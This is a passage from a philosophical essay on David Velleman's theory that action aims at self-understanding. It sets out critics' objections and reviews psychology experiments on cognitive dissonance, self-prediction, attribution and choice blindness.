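The walker on Fifth Avenue already knows that he is moving his legs, so an expectation that he will move them would not be enough. He wants a description that connects his movements with his motives and circumstances, such as "going home from work". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy complains that Velleman keeps switching between knowing *what* one is doing and knowing *why*. Velleman replies that an agent wants a description of the "what" that already implies the "why".

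### A haircut or a swim

Suppose it is Saturday morning and Larry has time for a haircut or a swim, but not both. It is a hot day and he loves the water. But his job interview is on Monday and, being vain, he never goes to one without a haircut. On Velleman's theory, he would decide roughly like this:

1. Larry wants to know what he is doing and why, so he holds back from both until he knows which he is going to do.
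2. He considers how well he would understand each of them. The heat would explain a swim, but he would be puzzled to find himself, of all people, facing an interview with his hair in a mess. The interview, his vanity and his habit would together explain a haircut.
3. The haircut makes better sense to him, so he comes to expect that he will go to Gus's. This expectation is his intention.
4. Now he will know what he is doing only if he goes to Gus's, so his desire to know joins his wish for tidy hair in moving him there.
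5. He goes. His expectation is true, and he understands what he is doing.

Velleman gives no numbers, but invented ones may help. Suppose the swim attracts Larry with a strength of 6 and the haircut with a strength of 5, and his desire to know what he is doing adds 3 to whichever he expects to do. If he expects the haircut, it wins by 8 to 6. If he expects the swim, it wins by 9 to 5. So either expectation would come true if he formed it. But if the swim attracted him with a strength of 10, he would go swimming even if he expected the haircut. In general, an agent can make either expectation true only if the difference between the two attractions is smaller than the strength added by his desire to know what he is doing.

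Ally doubts that such an agent governs himself. On Velleman's view, our motives influence us both directly and through our idea of them. Ally objects that we don't control how our motives appear to us any more than someone with a laptop in front of him controls whether he sees it. If acting autonomously is just acting on an accurate view of one's strongest motives, the agent doesn't determine anything.

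This is not quite fair to the theory. When the swim attracts Larry with a strength of 6 and the haircut with a strength of 5, he doesn't merely observe which motive is stronger, because he can get the haircut by expecting to get it. But Ally can ask what decides which action he expects. According to the theory, he expects the action that makes more sense to him, and he doesn't choose which one that is. One may answer that a juror can't choose what the evidence shows either, but we don't think she merely observes herself reaching a verdict.

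### What counts as a reason

Larry's interview is a reason for him to get a haircut because it would help him understand why he was getting one. Velleman generalises this by defining a reason for doing something as a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense to the agent. "Make sense" here must mean "be something he can explain", because the definition would be circular if it meant "have good reasons in its favour".

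Dancy asked how the theory could allow for reasons *against* doing something. Suppose he is shopping for shoes and realizes he doesn't need any. Velleman says this is a reason against buying shoes because it makes it harder for Dancy to understand why he is there. Dancy might well ask himself, "What am I doing?", and "Buying shoes I don't need" would answer him only in a perversely literal sense.

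Dancy also asked why a victim's screams would not give a torturer a reason to continue, since they tell him that he is causing terrible pain. Velleman replies that a reason has to explain an action, not merely tell the agent its effects. That answers the case of a torturer who is only keeping track of his results. But if the torturer knows that he is cruel, his cruelty and the screams together explain well why he goes on, so the screams do seem to be a reason for him. Velleman could accept this, since he already holds that it can make sense to do something bad in a mood like despair. Dancy would presumably ask why we should call this a reason *for* torturing anyone, rather than just the reason why the torturer does it.

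The theory does better with answers that do not fit the pattern of means and ends. You might say that you are whistling because you are happy, that you have a woman's picture on your wall because you admire her, or that you arrived early because you are punctual. Velleman thinks we can force only some of these answers into the form "I wanted a certain result, and this was the way to get it", and that even those lose something. On his theory they all work in the same way as Larry's interview, by connecting what the person is doing with something that explains it.

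On this account, if happiness is a reason for whistling, hatred should be a reason for the woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph. She understands the attack in light of her hatred, just as the whistler understands his whistling in light of his happiness. Hursthouse, by contrast, thinks the woman acts for no reason, because she isn't trying to achieve anything good.

Quinn's radio man is a harder case for Velleman. He knows that he is disposed to turn on radios, and this explains why he is turning one on. If "I'm punctual" is a proper answer to "Why are you doing that?", it isn't obvious why "I turn on radios" is not. Velleman could say that punctuality connects with many other things about a person, such as a dislike of keeping people waiting, while the radio man's disposition connects with nothing else about him. But then the radio man would still have a reason, though a very poor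 one, whereas Quinn thought he had none.

### The friendship that ended

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman argues that Davidson's conditions for acting for a reason leave something out. If they were enough, an account of action wouldn't need a desire for self-understanding. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend makes some offhand remarks, Velleman answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. On reflection, he realises that his grievances had been building up for weeks and had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp.

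Velleman's desires caused a decision, and the decision caused what he said. Nothing unusual happened in between, unlike in the case of Davidson's climber, who lost his grip out of nervousness. Yet Velleman might feel that his resentment was speaking, not he. He concludes that the standard story of desires and beliefs can be true of someone who takes no part in what they make him do. In that story, as Ally quotes him, "nobody - that is, no person - does anything".

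When a person does take part, he considers his motives and backs some of them. But if we explain this by imagining a little agent inside him, we will have to explain that agent too. So Velleman looks for a mental state that could do the agent's job and that the person cannot step back from while he is thinking about what to do. He can step back from his resentment, consider it and reject it. He can also consider his desire to understand himself, but only by trying to understand it, so the desire is still at work in him. Velleman compares it to the point between your eyes from which you see everything. You can see that point at a distance in a mirror, but you are still looking from it.

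If he had noticed during the conversation that he was trying to end the friendship, he would have had to ask himself whether this made sense. He might have remembered how fond he was of his friend and lowered his voice. Or, given his grievances, ending the friendship might have made sense to him, and he would have gone on to say exactly the same things. In that case he would have ended the friendship himself, because his understanding of what he was doing would have helped bring it about.

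Velleman accepts that the man in the original story was doing something, but counts it as "mere activity" rather than full-fledged action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several recent theories draw this distinction. Ally reports that Velleman also counts idle finger-drumming and Freudian slips of the tongue as mere activity. Ally thinks we don't need this category, because people drive cars and play the violin without attending to each movement, just as they drum their fingers without paying attention, and nobody doubts that driving and playing are actions. Ally suggests that a slip of the tongue is an ordinary action that is unintentional under some descriptions.

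By Anscombe's distinction between descriptions, the man in the quarrel intentionally answered his friend sharply and unintentionally ended the friendship, just as Larry unintentionally reminded his landlord of the rent. But he gave the sharp answers because some part of his mind was set on ending the friendship, so its end was not a mere side effect. Velleman's account at least tells us what to make of an aim that guides what someone says without his knowledge, which Anscombe's distinction does not.

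Alfred Mele, another critic, objected that Velleman concentrates too narrowly on action at its best. Velleman admits this. He thinks the word "action" applies to things that are close enough to some central examples, and that how close they must be depends on the context. People's ability to chew gum may raise interesting questions, he says, but far less interesting ones than their ability to choose between alternative futures for good reasons. This seems a reasonable way to start a theory, but it means the theory does not yet cover everything people do on purpose.

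### From a desire to an aim

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, gives an argument against the idea that the desire to act for good reasons could play the agent's part just as well. He distinguishes the *formal object* of an activity, which we can state only by using the idea of that activity, from its *substantive object*, which we can state independently. The formal object of a hunt is the quarry, but nobody can hunt knowing only that he is after "the quarry". He needs to know that it is, say, a fox. Likewise, nobody can set out to do "whatever there is reason to do" without some idea of what makes something a reason. Velleman later answers that reasons are whatever would help the agent understand what he is doing.

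Velleman at first described self-understanding as something every agent desires. Hussain (2004) explains in *The Guise of a Reason* that Velleman came to prefer calling it an aim of action, because an aim need not be one of a person's mental states. It can belong to the mechanisms that govern those states, much as a thermostat aims at a certain temperature without wanting anything. Velleman uses football to show how an aim can be constitutive of an activity. People who kick a ball around a field are playing football only if they are trying to score more goals than the other side. Someone may try to lose, but to do that he must fail in an attempt to win. If he just kicks the ball into his own net, his opponent can complain that there is no longer a game to lose.

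In his 2004 replies, Velleman decides he has gone too far. If the aim belonged only to some mechanism inside an agent, she could regard it like her allergy to cats, as something that happens in her by its own design and that she may deplore. But the aim was meant to explain what it is for the *agent* to act. So he now says that the inclination towards self-understanding is the agent, in the sense that behaviour guided by it counts as her own doing.

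Velleman still denies that self-understanding is the agent's *end*, because he takes an end to be "something that the agent understands himself as pursuing". Larry goes to Gus's to get his hair cut, not to understand himself. His aim of understanding himself affects which ends he adopts and whether he sticks to them. So if Velleman is right, people act on ends that they can understand themselves pursuing, but they do so because of an aim that they need not understand themselves as pursuing.

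In Velleman's later book *How We Get Along*, the aim of action is what a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls folk-psychological intelligibility. This means making sense in the everyday terms people use to explain one another, such as wants, beliefs, moods and habits.

### Believing without evidence

Rae Langton, in "Intention as Faith" (2004), objects that Velleman's intentions look like wishful thinking. Larry believes he will have a haircut partly because of what he wants. When he forms this belief, he doesn't yet have evidence that he will go to Gus's rather than the pool. We would ordinarily criticise somebody who believed things on that basis.

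Velleman replies that wishful thinking is a bad habit because wanting something to be true doesn't usually make it true. A man who believes his lottery ticket will win, because he would like it to, is almost certainly wrong. But Larry knows that he tends to do what he expects to do. As Velleman says about choosing lunch, "you are entitled to say whatever you like, because you'll have whatever you say".

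The 1992 reviewer objects that even if Larry's expectation is justified as soon as he has it, he must form it before it can justify itself, so he forms it without justification. When someone tells a waiter, "I'll have the salad," the words are both an order and a prediction, but the prediction depends on the order. The reviewer concludes that an intention must also contain something like an order, which comes before any belief about what one will do.

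Larry does know in advance, however, that if he expects the haircut he will have it, and that if he expects the swim he will have that. Either belief would therefore be safe, though he has no evidence for one over the other. So Langton is right that he has no evidence for what he comes to believe, and Velleman is right that he is in no more danger of error than someone who has evidence. If the point of evidence is to keep us from believing falsehoods, it is hard to see what is wrong with such a belief.

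But this reply works only when the expectation will fulfil itself. If the swim attracts Larry with a strength of 10, and he doesn't realise it, then his belief that he is going to have a haircut *is* wishful thinking. Many people who make New Year's resolutions are in this position. They believe they will go running every morning, and the belief has some effect on them, but not enough to make them do it.

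The reviewer adds that self-fulfilling expectations cannot even be true, because a true belief must conform to facts that do not depend on it. This seems too strict. If a doctor's confident prediction that a patient will recover cheers the patient up so much that he recovers, the prediction was true.

Ally raises a different doubt about whether these beliefs amount to knowledge. He recalls a patient described by William James who had no feeling in one arm. If someone held the arm still and told the patient, whose eyes were closed, to raise it to his head, he was astonished on opening his eyes to find that it hadn't moved. He had formed his expectation in the usual way and, as far as he could tell, had acted on it. Such expectations could still be knowledge in other cases, since every kind of belief is sometimes wrong. But the case suggests that our knowledge of what we are doing rests partly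 on the feeling in our limbs, through which we would normally notice that something had gone wrong. Velleman's theory therefore explains how we know what we are going to do better than it explains how we know that we are doing it.

### Changing the belief instead of the action

Suppose Larry has set out for Gus's barbershop and notices that he is drifting towards the pool. His desire to know what he is doing gives him a motive to turn back. But he could satisfy it just as well by giving up his belief that he is going to the barber and concluding that he must be going for a swim. If so, the desire doesn't seem to explain why people carry out their intentions.

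Velleman's answer relies on a distinction between *receptive* and *directive* cognition. In receptive cognition we accept something in response to its being true, as when Larry looks out of the window and sees rain. In directive cognition we accept something so as to make it true. When a directive cognition fails to fit the facts, we should correct the action, as with Anscombe's shopping list.

This describes well how an intention differs from a prediction, but it doesn't by itself explain why someone who desires only to know what he is doing should treat his expectation as directive. Velleman has two further replies. First, if Larry never does anything until he knows that he is going to do it, he can't end up at the pool and then revise his belief. He must revise it beforehand, which is just changing his mind. Second, Larry expected to get the haircut because it made better sense to him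 than the swim. If he changes his belief to match where his feet are taking him, he will know where he is going but understand less well why.

That is a good reply as long as the haircut makes better sense. When two actions make equally good sense, the desire for self-understanding gives Larry no reason to prefer his original plan to a new one. He could change his mind at every corner and understand each new plan as well as the last. The problem with this is more obviously that he would get nothing done than that he would fail to understand himself.

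### Intending without expecting

Michael Bratman thinks that treating intentions as beliefs misrepresents them. In one of his examples, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home. He knows that he is absent-minded and that once on his bicycle he tends to go straight home without thinking. If someone asked him whether he really would stop, he would have to say that he didn't know. He nevertheless seems to intend to stop.

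Velleman can answer that "intend" has two senses. In one, it means having something as a goal, and a man may have a goal without expecting to reach it. Velleman's theory is about the other sense, being *settled* on doing something, and if the man has no idea whether he will stop, he hasn't yet settled what he is going to do. That fits Bratman's own view of what intentions are for. But Bratman can reply that the man has settled what *to* do and has left open only whether he will remember to do it, so he needs a reminder rather than further deliberation about the bookshop.

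Bratman seems right about this, and the case of the carbon copier supports him. Ally makes a similar point about someone who announces that he will take a walk tomorrow evening. Velleman thinks such a statement expresses knowledge, which is why the hearer can rely on it. Ally points out that people often forget their intentions, change their minds or fail to carry them out. He suggests that the statement expresses a considered desire to take the walk and a belief that one probably will. Much of Velleman's theory could survive this change. If Larry thinks he will probably have a haircut, his desire to know what he is doing still favours having one. But the change doesn't cover the man with the bicycle, who doesn't even think he will probably stop.

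Bratman also argues that rules for beliefs can't replace rules for intentions. Suppose Larry intends to get a haircut and knows that he must leave home by noon to get one. He wrongly thinks that he has already decided to leave by noon, and so he believes that he will. His beliefs are coherent, but he doesn't intend the means to his end. Velleman could reply that this mistake is harder to make than it seems, because a belief that moves Larry to leave by noon is an intention to leave by noon. Larry can then make the mistake only if his belief doesn't move him, and Velleman has to explain why some of our beliefs about what we will do move us and others don't.

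Ally's other example is a woman who jumps in front of a moving vehicle to save a child. She has no time to think about what she is doing or why, yet she jumps intentionally and knows what she is doing. Velleman could reply that an expectation can form instantly and without words, but we have no sign of the expectation apart from the jump itself. He could instead say that her jump is not a central example of action, but it is odd to suggest that saving the child was less fully her own action than Larry's haircut was his.

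### Seeing that something is a reason

Suppose a man is about to knock a glass off a table. He thinks that he wants to save the glass and could do so by extending his hand, so he extends his hand. Hussain uses this example from Velleman to ask what happens when a person is aware of a reason. Velleman says that a person acts for a reason only if he responds to how it justifies his action. But on Velleman's theory, the man sees only that his wanting to save the glass would *explain* his extending his hand. Hussain doubts that seeing this is the same as seeing that he has a reason to extend it.

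Helping to explain an action might be what *makes* something a reason without being what it *is* to be a reason. Someone could then notice that a consideration helped to explain an action and still wonder whether it counted in favour of acting. The man with the last pack of cigarettes goes further and denies that it does. Hussain also considers the reply that helping to explain an action and being a reason are a single property thought of in two ways. Even then, a person could think of it in one way and not the other, and so be aware of the explanation without being aware of a reason.

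Velleman replies that the question is not open for someone who is deciding what to do. Deciding means looking for an action that will make sense, so anyone who is deciding will care about considerations that help to explain his actions. If he becomes indifferent to them, he has stopped deciding. He doesn't have to *think* of them as reasons, and Velleman uses this to explain weakness of will. People can be wrong about which considerations influence them. The smoker says that the last chance is no reason to smoke, but it may be influencing him the way reasons do.

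This seems a good account of the smoker, but it doesn't quite answer Hussain's question. He can agree that such considerations move everyone who makes decisions, and still ask why being moved by them counts as responding to a *justification*. He raises the same problem with two computers playing chess, one of which has a mechanism for breaking the rules whenever the other isn't checking. If the rules are nothing more than the way that computer's mechanisms work, it isn't clear why we should say it is cheating, as we naturally do, rather than correctly playing some other game.

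In response, Velleman gives up his hope of reducing the norms that govern belief to natural facts about how beliefs work. He now borrows an idea from the philosopher Nishiten Shah: when we call something a belief, we partly express our acceptance of the standard that it ought to be true. Our minds already regulate some of our thoughts for truth, and by accepting the standard we endorse this regulation and make it more reliable. Velleman suggests that people similarly adopt the standard of doing what makes sense, and so endorse a process that was already guiding them. Adopting it also helps them understand themselves, because someone who knows what she is for and against can more easily explain what she does.

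He concedes that almost everyone accepts truth as a standard for belief, while many philosophers think explicability has nothing to do with whether an action is correct. He attributes this to a prejudice in favour of means-end reasoning, and points again to the whistler and the punctual guest. These examples show that we accept explanations of this sort when we ask people what they are doing, but not that we think people ought to do whatever they could best explain. They also leave open whether an agent has to care about making sense.

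### The desire and the belief

Kieran Setiya agrees with Velleman that someone who acts for a reason has a belief about what she is doing and why. He objects that Velleman joins this belief to an aim of self-understanding without explaining why the two must go together. We can imagine a creature that has no desire to understand itself, but whose beliefs of the form "I am going to do this" lead straight to action. We can also imagine one that badly wants to understand itself but tries to do so by watching what it does and writing it down, like the detective in Anscombe's example.

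Velleman can reply that his theory does explain the connection. The desire for self-understanding explains why people form beliefs about what they will do before they act, instead of waiting to see, and how such beliefs can move them to act. This may be a good account of how human beings work. But Setiya wants to know why *anything* that acts for reasons would have to work this way, and showing that one mechanism could produce the connection doesn't rule out others.

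*Verdictive Organization of Desire* gives Setiya some support. It argues that people's ideas of what they most want can help determine what they most want. The argument starts from truisms about desire and the explanation of action, without any of Velleman's assumptions about what explains action. If the argument works, self-understanding can be partly self-fulfilling even in people who have no special desire to understand themselves.

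Ally goes further and argues that the desire for self-understanding does nothing at all. He imagines a man at an auction who raises his arm to bid for an antique alarm clock. Because of a rare disorder, the man was born without any drive to understand himself, but he has a perfect memory. If a friend asks what he is doing, he can answer at once that he is bidding for the clock. Ally compares Velleman to German villagers in an old story who still believed there was a horse inside a locomotive after someone had clearly explained to them how it worked.

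The example shows that the bidder can say what he is doing without the drive. But Velleman needs the drive mainly to explain why people hold back from an action until they understand it, and why they then do what they expected to do. The bidder is never in the position of the walker on Fifth Avenue, because his memory is perfect. He also differs from the man who quarrelled with his friend, because he sees his own motives clearly. If we gave him hidden grievances, he might ruin a friendship without noticing, and it would be natural to say that he hadn't quite done it himself. But he would have lacked an understanding of his motives, and a frank remark from his friend might have given him that even if he had no drive to look for it.

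## Experiments on how people fit their actions to their self-descriptions

In "From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy" (2000, reprinted in *Self to Self*, 2020), Velleman looks for evidence that people have a motive for doing what makes sense to them. Other philosophers had found this motive implausible. Velleman admits that he hopes the evidence supports it, because it would solve several philosophical problems about action, and that this hope is no reason to believe the motive exists.

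His starting point is Prescott Lecky, a psychologist whose *Self-Consistency* came out in 1945, four years after his death. Lecky thought that people need to live in a world they can understand, and that the most constant thing in each person's world is himself. So they try to think and behave in ways that fit their idea of who they are. Lecky describes an intelligent pupil who can't learn to spell, even with extra teaching. The pupil has accepted that he is a poor speller, and now he misspells words "for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief".

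Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerates, since many things may make someone a bad speller, but he would like to believe that this motive is one of them. For that to be true, the wish to understand oneself would have to affect what people do, and not just what they say about it afterwards. The resulting understanding could still be inaccurate, and some of the best-known experiments suggest that it often is.

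### A dollar for a lie

In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people perform a tedious task and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They offered some people $1 and others $20. Those who got $20 still thought the task was tedious, but those who got $1 came to believe it had been enjoyable. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and behaviour conflict.

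Velleman prefers a version of this explanation by the psychologist Elliot Aronson. Someone who was bored expects himself to say so, and is puzzled if he finds that he said the opposite. Being paid twenty dollars seems to explain the lie, but being paid one dollar doesn't. The real explanation was probably the experimenter's authority, which people tend to underestimate. The people paid one dollar therefore concluded that they had said they enjoyed the task because they had. As Velleman points out, this explains what they said only if they had enjoyed it *at the time*, so they must also have failed to notice that they had changed their minds.

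If Aronson is right, people want to understand themselves and will accept a false account to do so. But the experiment doesn't show that this desire affects what people do, because the participants had already told the lie when they accepted the false account.

Another psychologist, Daryl Bem, thought that no desire was needed. He held that people work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, for example by concluding that someone who said something for only a dollar must have meant it. Velleman replies that an onlooker who asks what a man's attitude must be wants to know the answer, and so does someone who asks this about himself. This reply is somewhat hasty, since we often reach conclusions about people without wanting to know anything. Velleman grants that interpretation can be automatic, but he cites later studies that he thinks show that a motive is involved in dissonance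 experiments.

That motive might be self-esteem. Lying for a dollar is foolish, so people may prefer to think they told the truth. Velleman accepts that nobody likes to look foolish, and that if self-esteem explained all the results, dissonance theory would lose most of its support.

The effect is also less secure than it seemed in 2000, when Velleman wrote that researchers had replicated it hundreds if not thousands of times. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, many of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse should have changed their opinions more than those who had little choice, since they couldn't explain the essay by saying that they had to write it. The laboratories found no significant difference between the two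 groups. Writing such an essay did shift opinions more than writing a neutral one, but the shift may have come from thinking up arguments for the opposing view.

### Making marks on paper

The walker on Fifth Avenue could see that he was walking but didn't know that he was, say, going home from work. Daniel Wegner and Robin Vallacher's theory of *action identification* applies to people in roughly his position. Its first principle is "that people do what they think they are doing". They also hold that people look for the most comprehensive description of their behaviour they can find, one that mentions their motives and goals.

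In a 1986 experiment that Velleman describes, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues gave people a clerical task and then a questionnaire about how well various descriptions fitted what they had just done. Some descriptions were mechanical, such as "making marks on paper", and others were more explanatory, such as "participating in an experiment". The last seven items suggested an altruistic motive to some participants, such as helping the experimenter, and a selfish motive to others, such as earning extra credit. The experimenters then left the room, and somebody else asked the participants which future experiments they would like to join.

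People who had thought of the task in mechanical terms were more likely to accept the suggested motive. They were also keener on future experiments advertised as a chance to do what they now thought of themselves as doing, whether that was helping or getting ahead.

This is better evidence for Velleman than the one-dollar lie, because a new self-description seems to have affected what people wanted to do next. Self-esteem doesn't explain the effect well, since "earning extra credit" is hardly flattering. Mere exposure to the questionnaire's wording doesn't fully explain it either, because people who already had a more explanatory description read the same words and were less affected.

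However, the experimenters did not choose which participants would think of the task mechanically. Perhaps people who describe their work as making marks on paper are more suggestible, or more willing to go along with what a psychologist seems to want. The experiment also measured only a preference stated on a form, and someone may choose an experiment that helps others and then not turn up.

### Predictions that come true

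Larry expects at breakfast to be in the barber's chair at noon, and on Velleman's theory this expectation helps to get him there. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman tested something similar. He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later they received the request. Other people received it without having predicted anything. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results of his three experiments:

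| Request | People in the study | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

Sherman asked some people to predict how they would behave. They predicted that they would resist pressure and act charitably much more often than people who weren't asked to predict actually did. But those who had made predictions then behaved much more as they had predicted, so Sherman called their errors "self-erasing".

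In the charity experiment, at least a third of those who predicted that they would agree must have refused when the time came. This is compatible with Velleman's theory, on which people may act against their expectations when they have a stronger motive.

A study of voters fits this idea fairly well. Before a 1987 primary election in Washington State, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked some registered voters whether they predicted that they would vote. Of those asked, 44 per cent voted, compared with 35 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among people who had voted moderately often in the past, making the prediction clearly raised turnout. Regular voters would have voted anyway. Of those who seldom voted, 75 per cent predicted that they would vote, but few did. Perhaps the moderate voters, like Larry choosing between his haircut and his swim, had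 closely balanced motives, and expecting to vote could tip the balance. But almost any small encouragement would work best on people who might go either way.

The voting studies relied on official records of who had voted, so politeness to the experimenter probably doesn't explain their results. But people may have acted on their principles rather than their predictions. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that making a prediction leads people to notice a gap between what they think they should do and what they do, which they then close by behaving better. As evidence, they note that the effect had appeared only where one answer was socially desirable. (They count refusing to sing over the telephone as desirable, since singing would be embarrassing.) Velleman's theory has no such restriction. It implies that if Larry expects to waste the afternoon, his desire to know what he is doing should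 make him more likely to waste it.

Spangenberg and Greenwald found 11 studies of such predictions, including one in which people who predicted whether they would use their health club went about twice as often over the next six months as people who were not asked. The average correlation between making a prediction and doing the desirable thing was 0.13. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between the two groups, the measure most later reviews use. Wood, Conner and colleagues found an average difference of 0.24 standard deviations over 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2015). If behaviour followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean that the average person who answered such a question did more of the behaviour than about 59 per cent of those who had not.

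More recent figures are lower, at least for health. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. It also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. The average was −0.02, effectively zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

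Unlike Sherman's experiments, many of these health trials asked about attitudes or past behaviour and did not require a definite prediction. Wood and colleagues also point out that field studies often count everyone who received a questionnaire, including people who never answered it. The trials therefore give us good reason to doubt that asking people questions changes their behaviour much, but they test less directly what happens when someone comes to expect that he will do a particular thing.

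It is also unclear why predictions affect behavior when they do. If people act on their predictions to reduce dissonance, the effect should be larger in studies where failing to do so would cause more discomfort. Wood and colleagues found little support for this, or for the ideas that questions bring people's attitudes to mind or lead them to rehearse the action mentally. But they relied largely on ratings of how uncomfortable people were likely to have been, so dissonance may still contribute.

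A weak effect would not refute Velleman. He thinks everyone forms expectations before acting, so the people researchers didn't question would have formed them too. On his view, the experiments compare people who have an expectation with people who have also told theirs to a researcher. Testing his theory directly would require stopping people from expecting to do anything and seeing whether they still acted.

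### Tidy children

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to get ten- and eleven-year-olds to stop littering. Adults repeatedly told one group that they *were* neat and tidy and another group that they *should be*. A third group heard nothing on the subject. The researchers measured how much the children used the wastebasket. According to a caption in Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, they tested the children again several weeks after the first measurements. The children who heard that they were tidy improved most. According to Velleman, their improvement also lasted, whereas the children who heard that they should be tidy improved only moderately and then went back to littering as much as the third group.

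In a second study, seven- and eight-year-olds did better in mathematics after being told repeatedly that they were good at it, or that they were keen to do well, than after being told that they should be.

This looks like Lecky's poor speller in reverse, with the children accepting a description of themselves and then behaving in a way that fits it. But Miller and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. If a teacher tells you you should be tidy, you may gather that you aren't, and you can also tell that she is trying to change you. Being told you are tidy avoids both problems. And in the mathematics study, children who were simply rewarded for solving problems also did well.

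A later study separated praise from description more carefully. As Velleman reports, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) let children win marbles in a game and got them to give some to poor children. The researchers then praised some of the children for giving and told others that they had given because they liked to help people. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks led the children to give more marbles afterwards. But when the children could later give coloured pencils to classmates, only those who had been told that they liked to help gave more.

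The difference did not appear at other ages. Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds. Grusec and Redler thought the youngest children did not yet understand what it means to be a helpful person, and that the oldest could infer from the praise alone that they were helpful people. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

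These results are some evidence that a self-description can affect behaviour in new situations, where praise for one act might not, but they don't show why. A child who has been told he is helpful may help because acting otherwise would puzzle him, or because he likes being thought helpful and wants to keep deserving it. Velleman admits that a desire for self-esteem could in principle explain the results of all the studies in which the description is flattering.

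### Descriptions nobody would want

If people also live up to unflattering descriptions of themselves, self-esteem can't be the explanation. Aronson and Carlsmith tried to show that they do in 1962. They asked people to pick out schizophrenics from photographs cut at random from a Harvard yearbook. There were no right answers, so the experimenters could tell people anything about how they were doing. They told some that they had done badly for a long time and then suddenly done well. When these people could redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than people who were told they had done badly throughout. They seemed to prefer doing badly as usual to having a success they couldn't explain.

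Velleman reports that attempts to replicate this result have had only intermittent success. The psychologist William Swann suggested that an idea of yourself picked up half an hour ago may not be firm enough to act on. The most convincing replication studied people who already had a low opinion of themselves and were fairly certain of it.

Swann's own experiments found that people with a low opinion of themselves tend to choose partners who share that opinion. They also believe criticism more readily when it confirms their opinion, and remember it better. This is good evidence that people don't only want to feel better about themselves. But as Velleman notes, the experiments concern how people collect opinions from others. Lecky's pupil would have to act on a self-description by misspelling words.

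Emotions may offer a better test, because people don't usually think being angry reflects well on them. In 1974 Dolf Zillmann and colleagues had someone make participants angry and then had them exercise hard. Some got a chance to retaliate soon after the exercise, while others had to wait longer. Those who waited retaliated more. The researchers proposed that people know why their hearts are pounding just after exercise, but a little later, when they are still stirred up but no longer thinking about the exercise, they take what they feel for anger.

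A study from the following year supports this. The researchers identified a period after exercise when its effects continued but people no longer noticed them. People reported greater sexual arousal from erotic material shown during this period than from the same material shown earlier or later. If bodily excitement alone were responsible, the effect should have been at least as great immediately after the exercise.

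Velleman concludes that people tend to act on what they think they feel as well as on what they actually feel. That seems right, but we don't need a desire for consistency to explain it. If a man notices that he is furious with someone, he may infer that the other person treated him very badly, and may retaliate for that reason. His belief about what he feels then affects his actions in the same way as his other beliefs.

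### Reasons for choices nobody made

If people act on their ideas about themselves, it matters whether those ideas are true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour, and explain it with whatever cause seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

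The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choices, but they may have been right about their reasons. Suppose a woman says she chose the right-hand pair of stockings for its knit. Its position may have led her to think it was better knitted, and she may have chosen it because she thought so. In that case, her explanatory reason is the one she gives, although she doesn't know why the knit seemed better to her.

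*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, describes an experiment with 120 participants. An experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. He then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of the pairs he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time. Even counting those who later said they had suspected something, they detected no more than about a quarter.

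Most people who missed a switch explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen didn't have, so those features can't have been their reason for choosing her. The researchers call this *choice blindness* and have since found it with the taste of jam and people's moral and political opinions.

In a further study from 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose between the same faces again. Those they had deceived about their first choice became more likely to choose the face they had originally turned down. They seem to have believed the reasons they had given for preferring that face, or at least to have acted as if they did, rather than just giving the researcher an answer to be polite. This is fairly good evidence that what people say about themselves can influence their later choices even when it is false.

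These results make it riskier to rely on people's answers to "Why?". Anscombe's question is supposed to bring out an order that is already there in what someone is doing, but a person may also make up an answer on the spot, especially when we ask afterwards. While the man at the pump is still pumping, we can tell him that the poison is old, for example, and see whether what he does next fits his answer. The Intelligibility Constraint also requires an action to make sense to the agent when she acts, so a good explanation five minutes later is not enough. Dave had no explanation, even with a driver standing over him. Since most people invent reasons so easily, his failure to do so makes it more credible that he had none.

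Doris (2016), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, takes recent psychology to show that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour. Philosophers usually hold that morally responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness. If both claims are true, people typically fall short of morally responsible agency.

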